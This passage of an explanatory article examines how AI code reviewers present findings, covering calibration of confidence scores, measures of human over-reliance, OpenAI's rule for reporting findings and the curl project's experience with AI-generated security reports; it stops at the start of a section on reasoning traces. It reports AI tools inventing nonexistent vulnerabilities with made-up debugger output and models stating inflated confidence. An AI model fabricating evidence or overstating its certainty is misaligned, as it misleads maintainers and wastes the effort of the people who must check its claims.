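# How AI reviewers should present their findings: confidence, visible reasoning and learning from wrong results

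## What an AI reviewer's finding is, and how responses to it are measured

An AI reviewer is a system, usually built on a large language model, that reads someone's work and reports problems in it. The work may be a change to a program, a scientific paper or a funding proposal. AI review is already routine in software, where programmers submit changes to a shared code base as pull requests, which others can comment on before anyone merges them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. A person then decides what to do about each reported problem. Some of the reports are wrong, and the person often lacks the time or knowledge to tell which.

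Information shown alongside the claim, such as a confidence score, a page of reasoning or a link to the faulty line, can sway that decision. These additions are meant to help people act on correct reports and ignore wrong ones, but they may only make people more likely to accept any report. Telling these effects apart requires careful definitions and some arithmetic.

### The parts of a finding

A finding is one specific claim an AI reviewer makes about the work under review, such as that the code has a bug, that a statement is unsupported or that the work should be rejected. A review may contain a dozen findings, and each is right or wrong on its own.

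Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from OpenAI's own code. A server sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`. If a developer changes the last word to `done`, the code still compiles, but any program that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification. The AI reviewer asks the developer to keep the existing name because another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud, listens for it. The reviewer also cites a rule in AGENTS.md, a file where the team keeps guidance for coding agents.

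The *claim*, the part that is true or false, is that the new name will break Codex Cloud. The *location* is the changed line. The *explanation* is that clients listen for this exact name, so a new name cuts them off, even though the notification still counts as experimental. The *evidence* is the cited rule, which the developer can open and read. It is only partial, because the rule shows that the team wants the name preserved, but it would take a search of the client's code to show whether anything listens for it. The *suggested fix* is to keep the old name or add a second event alongside it.

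The comment states its claim as fact and lacks the sixth part, *confidence*. The template in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for developers, gives every finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, along with a title of at most 80 characters, a body, a file and line range, and a priority from 0 to 3. A script then prints the score at the foot of the comment. The layout in Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for that company's reviewer, has a severity mark, a location, a one-line statement of the issue and a collapsible section on why the system flagged the issue and how it verified it. Severity and priority grade how much a problem would matter if it were real, though they are easy to misread as confidence. A reviewer can be unsure of a finding it marks as severe, or nearly certain of a trivial one. How far a confidence score can be trusted depends on its calibration,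 which is how closely stated confidence matches how often findings are correct.

An explanation in this sense is a justification, meaning a case for believing the claim. It does not have to describe how the model arrived at the claim, and neither does the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many models write before they answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the match between displayed reasoning and the model's real process.

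### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Precision and recall measure an AI reviewer's findings before anyone responds to them. Precision is the share of its reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real problems that it reports. Measuring recall requires a list of known problems, which developers usually plant or collect. Srikanth reports such a test at OpenAI, on code changes with known violations of a team's rules. When given the rules, the reviewer recovered 98% of the findings it should have made, against 58.3% in the baseline condition. The test also included harmless changes, to check whether the reviewer would leave them alone. Instructing a reviewer to report everything suspicious raises recall but lowers precision. Trębacz and colleagues made the opposite trade-off in their deployed reviewer, deliberately giving up some recall because they believed developers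 stop using a noisy tool.

A finding that reports a problem which does not exist or does not matter is a false alarm. (Psychologists who use signal detection theory give that name to the *person's* mistake of accepting such a finding, so readers who move between the two literatures need to watch the term.) Once a person has responded, each finding falls into one of four cells:

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
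|---|---|---|
| **Finding is correct** | A real problem gets attention | Under-reliance |
| **Finding is wrong** | Over-reliance | A false alarm does no further harm |

Accepting a finding means acting as if it were true, for instance by rewriting the code or marking down the paper. The table leaves out problems that the AI reviewer never reports, because they produce no finding. People can also over-rely on a review that reports no problems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat such a review as a guarantee. Presenting findings better will not reduce this kind of over-reliance.

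Rates of over-reliance are easy to confuse because they can have different denominators. The usual rate is the share of *wrong* findings that people accept. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, instead report "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. False trust falls whenever the AI improves, even if people's judgement stays the same.

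Someone who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have made the same mistake alone, without relying on the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively and found that 20 of them asked people for an answer before showing the AI's. Researchers can then count only the cases where the two answers differ. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who started out wrong switch to a correct AI answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the AI's is wrong. These measures isolate the AI's influence better, but they fit review work imperfectly, because a developer has often given no thought to a line of code until a comment appears on it, so there is no first answer to compare with.

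### Discrimination and response bias

People may accept more correct findings because they have become better at telling them from wrong ones, or because they are accepting more findings overall. The first is a change in discrimination, the ability to accept correct findings and reject wrong ones. The second is a change in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject findings regardless of whether they are correct.

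Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to study people who oversee AI outputs. The model behind it is simple. Every finding leaves the reader with some impression of how convincing it is. Correct findings are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, like two bell curves with different peaks. The reader sets a cut-off somewhere and accepts whatever lies above it. Let *H* be the acceptance rate for correct findings and *F* the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then:

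d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. So d′ is the distance between the two peaks, and it is zero when people accept correct and wrong findings equally often. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative when people lean towards accepting findings and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

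Some papers define a hit the opposite way. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's use of AI, a "hit" is an error that the person catches. This leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. The paper also addresses acceptance rates of 100%, for which z is infinite. The standard correction adds a half to the number accepted and one to the total, so someone who accepts four out of four correct findings is scored as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

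Consider three hypothetical displays of the same findings. With display A, people accept 75% of correct findings and 50% of wrong ones. With display B, they accept 90% and 73%, and with display C, 75% and 30%. If the AI reviewer is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 findings 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. With display A, people accept 60 of the 80 and reject 10 of the 20, so they judge 70 correctly. The figures for displays B and C are calculated the same way.

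| | Display A | Display B | Display C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct findings accepted | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong findings accepted | 50% | 73% | 30% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Criterion, c | −0.34 | −0.95 | −0.08 |
| Judged correctly if the AI is right 80% of the time | 70% | 77.4% | 74% |
| Judged correctly if the AI is right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Wrong findings accepted, per 100 findings, if the AI is right 80% of the time | 10 | 14.6 | 6 |

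Displays A and B have the same d′, so B doesn't help people tell good findings from bad any better than A does. It only makes them more willing to accept findings. Yet B scores highest when the AI is usually right, ahead even of C, which does improve discrimination, because agreeing with a mostly correct source is usually correct. A person who accepted every finding without reading it would score 80%, higher than people score with any of the three displays.

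That does not make B the best display, because people accept more than twice as many wrong findings with B as with C. B's lead also depends on the AI's precision, and C does better when precision is below about 74%. The lead further assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. With the AI right 80% of the time, C becomes the better choice once acting on a wrong finding is about 1.4 times as harmful as ignoring a correct one. The relative harm depends on the setting. For example, wrongly rejecting a grant proposal does more harm than making an unnecessary edit to a private script.

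Real data show something close to the contrast between A and B. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who had no AI, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher d′, but their criterion was no different from anyone else's. The signal here was the theme, not the correctness of the AI, so the results apply only loosely to judgements of whether an AI's finding is right. Still, a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the change in c.

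Accuracy also hides differences in Palod and colleagues' experiment. People judged AI answers to hard exam problems, half of them wrong. One group saw the model's raw reasoning trace and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups were right 60.4% of the time. The trace group accepted 76% of correct answers and about 55% of wrong ones, while the group with two-sided arguments accepted 68% and about 47%. The rates for wrong answers are worked back from the published figures. On these pooled numbers, d′ is roughly 0.58 for the trace group and 0.54 for the other, so the groups differed in how readily they accepted answers but hardly at all in how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

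People can also be biased towards rejecting the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people had first answered wrongly and the AI then gave the right answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those figures imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means that people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were markedly reluctant to change their answers. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, this reluctance lost them more than it gained. Berger and colleagues show that the best criterion depends on who is more accurate, so a bias towards accepting helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate.

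### Why ratings of trust and helpfulness are no substitute

Many studies ask people whether they trust the reviewer or found a comment useful, which is much easier to do. But a trust rating doesn't measure whether the AI was right. People who trust a reviewer and accept all its findings are well served if it is excellent and badly served if it is not, yet they will give it the same rating in both cases. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

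Ratings also do not reliably predict what people do. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they were sceptical of AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. Its social advantages seem to have outweighed their doubts. Palod and colleagues' participants rated reasoning traces and their summaries as the least helpful displays for understanding how the model had reached its answer, though the group that saw full traces tied for the best accuracy.

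Companies that run AI reviewers mostly have records of behaviour instead, namely thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the author changed the code. These are better than questionnaires, but they measure acceptance. At OpenAI, for example, over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Neither number is the share of comments that were correct. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from the coding-agent developer OpenHands, defines precision itself as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporate. By that definition, the AI reviewer would score 70% with display A, 86.6% with B and 66% with C, although its true precision is 80% with all three. A company that tuned its product to this score would choose B, which lets through the most wrong findings, and reject the display that helps its users most.

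To fill all four cells, someone has to establish independently which findings were correct, including those people rejected. This is easy in a laboratory but takes a lot of work in the field, so most of the evidence on discrimination comes from laboratories.

### What laboratory studies can miss

That control makes the experiments less realistic. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and 7 simulated the AI. In nearly half, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Lay participants are suitable for studying how non-experts respond, but a non-expert who has to act on a review of their own work is in a different position from someone paid a few dollars to click through examples.

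One difference is the error rate. Palod and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong on half of the problems. They point out that with a near-perfect AI, people who accept everything are right most of the time, so every display looks good. This reasoning is sound for an experiment on discrimination, but it means the accuracy figures do not carry over to a reviewer with 80% or 95% precision. One can reweight the two acceptance rates, as in the table above, but the rates themselves may well change, because people who see a wrong finding one time in twenty may check less than people who see one every other time.

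Low stakes are another concern. Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the effect of raising them in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Everyone could earn 50 cents per correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents per mistake, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to get the bonus. The threat of losing money did not make people more discerning. If anything, they abandoned correct first answers slightly more often when the AI contradicted them, although pressure did not reliably predict either reliance measure in the regressions. Time pressure lowered accuracy. I don't think this proves that stakes are irrelevant. Losing 80 cents over a stranger's hotel review matters less than a fault in one's own product, and people alone score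 only about 55% on this task, so extra effort could do little to improve their answers.

Some of the over-reliance in the literature may also be a product of monotonous experiments. People commonly make 20 to 50 near-identical decisions in a row, and they may start to click "agree" out of boredom. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this at LMU Munich in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with a simple AI model's prediction on display. The study varied whether people also saw highlighted words as an explanation, and whether they did all 50 tasks in one session or in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Each block of five tasks contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the AI was right 80% of the time and the researchers could track over-reliance block by block.

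Over-reliance rose during the single long session. The share of people who agreed with the wrong prediction increased by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or some 13 points from the first block to the last, while the time per task fell. Either boredom or growing trust in a mostly correct AI would produce this pattern, and the short sessions, which were meant to separate the two explanations, did not do so. People in the short sessions were no less over-reliant overall, and by one analysis were more so. Comments in the exit survey suggest this was because ten short sessions annoyed people about as much as one long one. Zhang and colleagues call the question open, and a study of 47 people spread over four conditions could hardly have settled it.

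Comparisons between displays within one experiment, where everyone works through the same series, therefore deserve more weight than absolute rates of over-reliance. Even those comparisons can mislead, because over-reliance may change differently over time under different displays. In the short sessions, it rose for people who saw explanations and fell slightly for people who did not. The difference was statistically significant but rests on very few participants. If it is real, the effect of a display depends partly on how many findings the reader has already worked through.

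## Calibrated confidence and the choice of which findings to report

A confidence score can help a reader decide how seriously to take a finding, and it can help the developer of an AI reviewer decide which findings to show at all. Both uses depend on whether the scores match how often findings are correct and on whether correct findings get higher scores than wrong ones. These two properties are easy to confuse.

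### What calibration measures

A reviewer is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level p, a fraction p of the findings it gives that level are correct. A single finding is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether the reviewer is calibrated. Researchers therefore group items with similar confidence scores and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

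The result is a reliability table, like the one Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

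| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine problems, where its own probabilities implied about 54. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such a table into one number. It takes the gap in each row, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of items:

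ECE = Σ (items in row ÷ all items) × |average stated − share correct|

The top row contributes 42/87 × 0.477, or 0.23, and the whole table comes to 0.513, so the stated probabilities were too high by about 51 percentage points on average. ECE changes somewhat with the choice of rows. The Brier score avoids this because it is calculated item by item, as the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one. The model scored 0.351, on a scale where 0 is perfect and stating 50% every time gives 0.25.

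The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a reviewer gets the best expected score by stating its honest confidence. If a finding has probability q of being correct and the reviewer states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating confidence and hedging both make the expected score worse.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. Consider three hypothetical reviewers that report the same 100 findings, of which 70 are correct:

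| | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 80 findings (64 correct) | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence on the other 20 (6 correct) | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It measures how well the score separates correct findings from wrong ones, as d′ does for a person's judgments. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

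The flat reviewer states 70% every time and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help anyone choose which findings to check or drop, just as a chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt. The inflated reviewer has the worst Brier score of the three, yet it sorts findings exactly as well as the graded one. A developer who kept records would discover that its "70%" means 30% and could relabel it, but relabelling wouldn't help the flat reviewer because it gives every finding the same score.

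The real model was closer to the inflated type. Its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The model also chose the problems itself, and selecting the items with the highest estimates tends to favor overestimated ones. An AI reviewer makes a similar selection when it reports the suspicions it considers strongest.

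### Where a confidence number comes from

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model return an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the score is generated text, and the researchers caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

A second source is the probability that a language model computes for each possible next piece of text. A developer can ask the model whether a finding is true or false and read off the probability of "true". Companies often do not share these probabilities with outsiders.

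Measuring agreement across repeated samples doesn't require such access. The developer runs the same review ten times, and a finding that appears in eight runs gets a score of 80%. This multiplies the cost of the review, and it gives high scores to mistakes that the model makes consistently.

Developers can also train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training cut a model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy stayed at about 35%. The model was still usually wrong, but it no longer stated high confidence in its wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward stated confidence directly with a proper scoring rule. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models start out using a narrow range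 of numbers, which hinders this training because it seldom samples any others. The paper proposes first teaching the model to use a wider range, with targets derived from the model's own repeated attempts. This improved both calibration and sorting across 16 benchmarks.

A simpler fix is to correct a reviewer's confidence estimates afterwards. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefits and limits of this approach. On 100 hard programming tasks, AI agents estimated the probability that a patch written by an agent built on the same model was correct. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, and 22% worked. Claude Opus 4.5's was 61%, and 27% worked.

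They then told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, a standard reviewer had given a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

Over all the tasks, bug-hunting lowered GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell by about as much on good patches as on bad ones (0.11 and 0.12), so it separated good patches from bad no better than before. Rescaling the original estimates to fit the known outcomes lowered ECE to 0.01 without a second review. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stayed at 0.58, barely above chance. For Claude, bug-hunting raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, which suggests that the extra scrutiny did find something, although the improvement was not statistically significant. Miscalibrated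 estimates are therefore fairly easy to correct if someone has records of outcomes, but it is much harder to improve how well a reviewer separates good patches from bad.

### How well current models do

Models have tended to be overconfident, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. On easy science questions, the models were underconfident. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34%, but the true chance was under 10%.

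Newer models do better on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the worst models in its June 2026 group were overconfident by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) reports a median ECE of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *ConfidenceBench*, which tested slightly older models, five of the 15 had worse Brier scores than they would have earned by guessing at random and stating chance-level confidence.

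Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits, but its Ultra version was off by 51 points on conjectures. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found something similar with financial documents. On a simple chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time. When leading models had to link five facts scattered through a large folder, they were right between 38% and 71% of the time, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether right or wrong. To find out whether its reviewer's confidence scores are reliable, a team has to test them on its own kind of work.

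Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to AI review in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They gave models 9,852 items, mostly AI-written answers, and asked whether each contained a certain kind of error. GPT-6 Sol, the most accurate judge on three of the five kinds of error, had an ECE of 0.157. It gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of 90% or more, and a reader who checked only the remaining verdicts would have missed 69% of its mistakes. The other five judges were cheaper models that return only a verdict and a probability. Their average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, about as good as the graded reviewer in the table above. Confidence was least informative when judges checked whether a response had followed its instructions, which is a common task in code review.

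Tests of AI reviewers need clean work as well as flawed work. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of trading-strategy tests, each pair identical except for one planted flaw. When asked an open question about the code, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 13 of the 48 flawed versions and reported flaws in 45 of the 48 clean ones, often citing a legitimate safeguard as the fault. When the prompt listed the eight possible kinds of flaw, the model caught every flawed version and its false alarms fell to 10. Adding a warning that clean strategies were common eliminated the remaining false alarms. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, still flagged 38 of the 48 clean versions after the same warning. Even among verdicts above 85% confidence, 35% of those on clean work were false alarms. The examples were small and synthetic, but they show that a reviewer's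 precision can depend heavily on a sentence in its prompt.

When confidence scores only weakly separate correct answers from wrong ones, filtering by confidence also removes many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a typical AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its less confident answers means losing more than half of the correct ones.

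### OpenAI's rule for reporting a finding

How many correct findings are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one depends on what each costs. Trębacz and colleagues write this down as a formula for OpenAI's code reviewer. The reviewer should look for findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Someone has to check the finding whether it is right or wrong, so the middle term carries no probability. Suppose that a correct finding saves 60 minutes of later repair, that a check takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 15, perhaps on an unnecessary edit. With p for the probability that the finding is correct, its expected value in minutes is

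60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 25

This is positive when p is above 1/3. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves a net 12.5 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 10. In general, the break-even probability is (checking + false alarm) ÷ (saving + false alarm).

If better evidence cuts the check from 10 minutes to 2, the break-even point drops to 17/75, or about 0.23, and the reviewer can report findings it previously had to hold back. Severity has an even larger effect. For a bug that would take ten hours to repair, with the original 10-minute check, the break-even point is 25/615, or about 4%. A single confidence threshold for all findings is therefore a mistake, because it will suppress warnings about unlikely but serious bugs or let through many trivial findings.

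The rule depends on accurate probabilities. In the earlier table, 20 findings had a 30% chance of being correct. With a 10-minute check, reporting each one loses 2.5 minutes on average, so the graded reviewer would withhold them. The inflated reviewer gives the same findings 70%, which makes the predicted gain 27.5 minutes each, so it reports them all. This does little damage, losing 50 minutes in total against the 2,800 gained from the other 80 findings. The damage grows quickly if the reviewer also has many weak suspicions. Suppose it reports 100 more findings that are right 10% of the time but have a stated confidence of 50%. The predicted gain is 12.5 minutes each, but each actually loses 17.5 on average, and together they cancel more than 60% of the benefit.

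Checking time is as uncertain as the probability. In a 2025 talk on the same work, Trębacz recalled several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong until an hour of digging showed that the reviewer was right. If checking takes 60 minutes, the formula becomes 75p − 75, so reporting even a certain finding has no net benefit. The rule also assumes that the check gives the right answer. A reader without the expertise to check may just act on the finding, and then the harm to consider is that of a wrong change to the work.

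Trębacz and colleagues call OpenAI's balance of precision and recall "an opinionated guess" and allow teams to adjust it through instructions. Precision and recall can also improve together. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when they gave it the whole code base and let it run code than when they showed it only the changed lines. For checking code during the training of other models, they recommend the opposite balance, which is to report as many suspected errors as possible. This fits the formula because no person has to read those reports.

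In the deployment that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, developers made a change after 46% of review comments on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, compared with 53% on code written by people. These figures, like the overall rate of 52.7%, measure how often developers acted on comments, not whether the comments were correct. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer follow-up bug fixes after merging, which is better evidence of benefit, but they give no figure.

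Withholding doubtful findings makes a reviewer's comments more reliable, but it also makes a clean review, one that reports no problems, more likely to have missed a bug. Suppose 30 of every 100 code changes contain a serious bug. Ignoring false alarms, a reviewer that catches 80% of the bugs returns 76 clean reviews, 6 of which (8%) miss a bug. If a stricter reporting threshold lowers the share caught to 60%, 12 of 82 clean reviews (15%) miss one. This strengthens OpenAI's warning against treating a clean review as a guarantee, which Trębacz said in the talk people were already starting to do.

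### What false alarms cost the curl project

The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, have experienced each term of that formula as recipients of reports. Anyone can send them a report of a security hole. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, wrote in September 2025 that three or four reports arrived each week and that each could take the team of seven anything from hours to several days to assess (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

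Many reports at that time described vulnerabilities that AI had made up. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one that described a nonexistent crash in a nonexistent function, with made-up debugger output as proof. Sending such a report took almost no effort, and all the work fell to the people who had to refute it. Curl's bounty for real vulnerabilities encouraged people to send reports on the chance of being paid, and the project stopped offering it early in 2026.

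Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that the invented reports have been practically gone since the spring and that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, if far too long. But the workload has grown. In his weekly email of October 24, 2026, he counted about ten new reports a day over one stretch. Better reports also take longer to process, according to his talk, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Because its main maintainers were close to exhaustion, the project decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public from October 26 so that outsiders could share the work (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

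The most recent figures come from a scan by Anthropic that curl had signed up for. On November 5 it delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision is 91% if the claim is that something is wrong with the code, and 11% if the claim is that there is a security hole. A confidence score would therefore have to specify which claim it refers to. A score of 90% could be well calibrated for the first claim but far too high for the second, which was the one in the email's subject line. Some of the gap exists because curl recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up only about 43% of the vulnerability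 reports it received earlier in the year. Many of the 36 bugs had never troubled any user, so the benefit of finding each one was also small. The one finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards. Its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so applying it unread would have done far more harm than wasting 15 minutes.

Curl also provides a test of whether an empty review means that no vulnerabilities remain. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in the code and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE had found six vulnerabilities, according to the company's own account, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The October release then fixed 22, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*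 (2026). One of them had the second-highest severity rating, which curl had given only twice since 2021.

### What readers make of stated confidence

A reviewer that has an informative confidence score still has to convey it to the reader. Most AI output carries no number, and people infer confidence from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about the model's confidence fails to reach readers. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read AI answers to 40 questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

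| Model and questions | AUROC, model's own probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had a usable signal about which answers were wrong, but their ordinary explanations conveyed very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

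In a second experiment, with 179 people, answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People appropriately gave lower estimates for less sure answers. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Length thus shifted response bias without improving discrimination. The long reports that curl's maintainers complain about may therefore be more persuasive to an inexperienced reader, as well as slower to check.

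Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest display of the model's confidence by keeping only the cases where the wording matched its internal probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the questions did not. Most of them lacked the knowledge to answer alone, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. This may matter less in AI review, because someone who doubts a finding can leave the work as it is or ask an expert, without coming up with an alternative. The models in this study are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

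The experiment tested only words, so it cannot show whether a number would have worked better, but research on how people read probability words gives some reason to think it would. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects decades of such measurements. In one, "likely" meant 72% on average, and in another the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. With the figures used earlier, every value in that range justifies a report. But if a finding takes 30 minutes to check, the break-even point is 60%, so some readings of "likely" would justify a report and others would not. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people agree reasonably well on "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but that in earlier research some readers took one expression to mean almost 0% and others almost 50%.

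People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). A reader may therefore think "this might be a security hole" is a more probable claim than "this might be a typo", even if the reviewer is equally unsure of both. A reviewer can keep probability and severity separate by giving the probability as a number alongside a severity rating.

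A number avoids these misreadings, but the model can still get the number wrong. GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper judges that Liu and colleagues tested, gave a confidence of at least 90% to about two thirds of its verdicts and was right on 77% of those, so a label of "90%" would have misled readers. A label that gave the model's track record, such as "77% of past verdicts at this level were correct", would have been accurate if someone had checked enough past verdicts of the same kind.

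## What displayed reasoning does and does not reveal

A track-record label applies to a whole group of findings, so a reader can't use it to pick out the wrong ones. Displayed reasoning seems to make this possible, because a reader who sees the steps that led a reviewer to report a bug can look for the one that went wrong. Whether this works depends partly on what kind of text the reviewer shows.

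### Traces, summaries and justifications

A raw reasoning trace is often very long and full of false starts. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, usually written by a second model. A justification comes after the model has settled on an answer.

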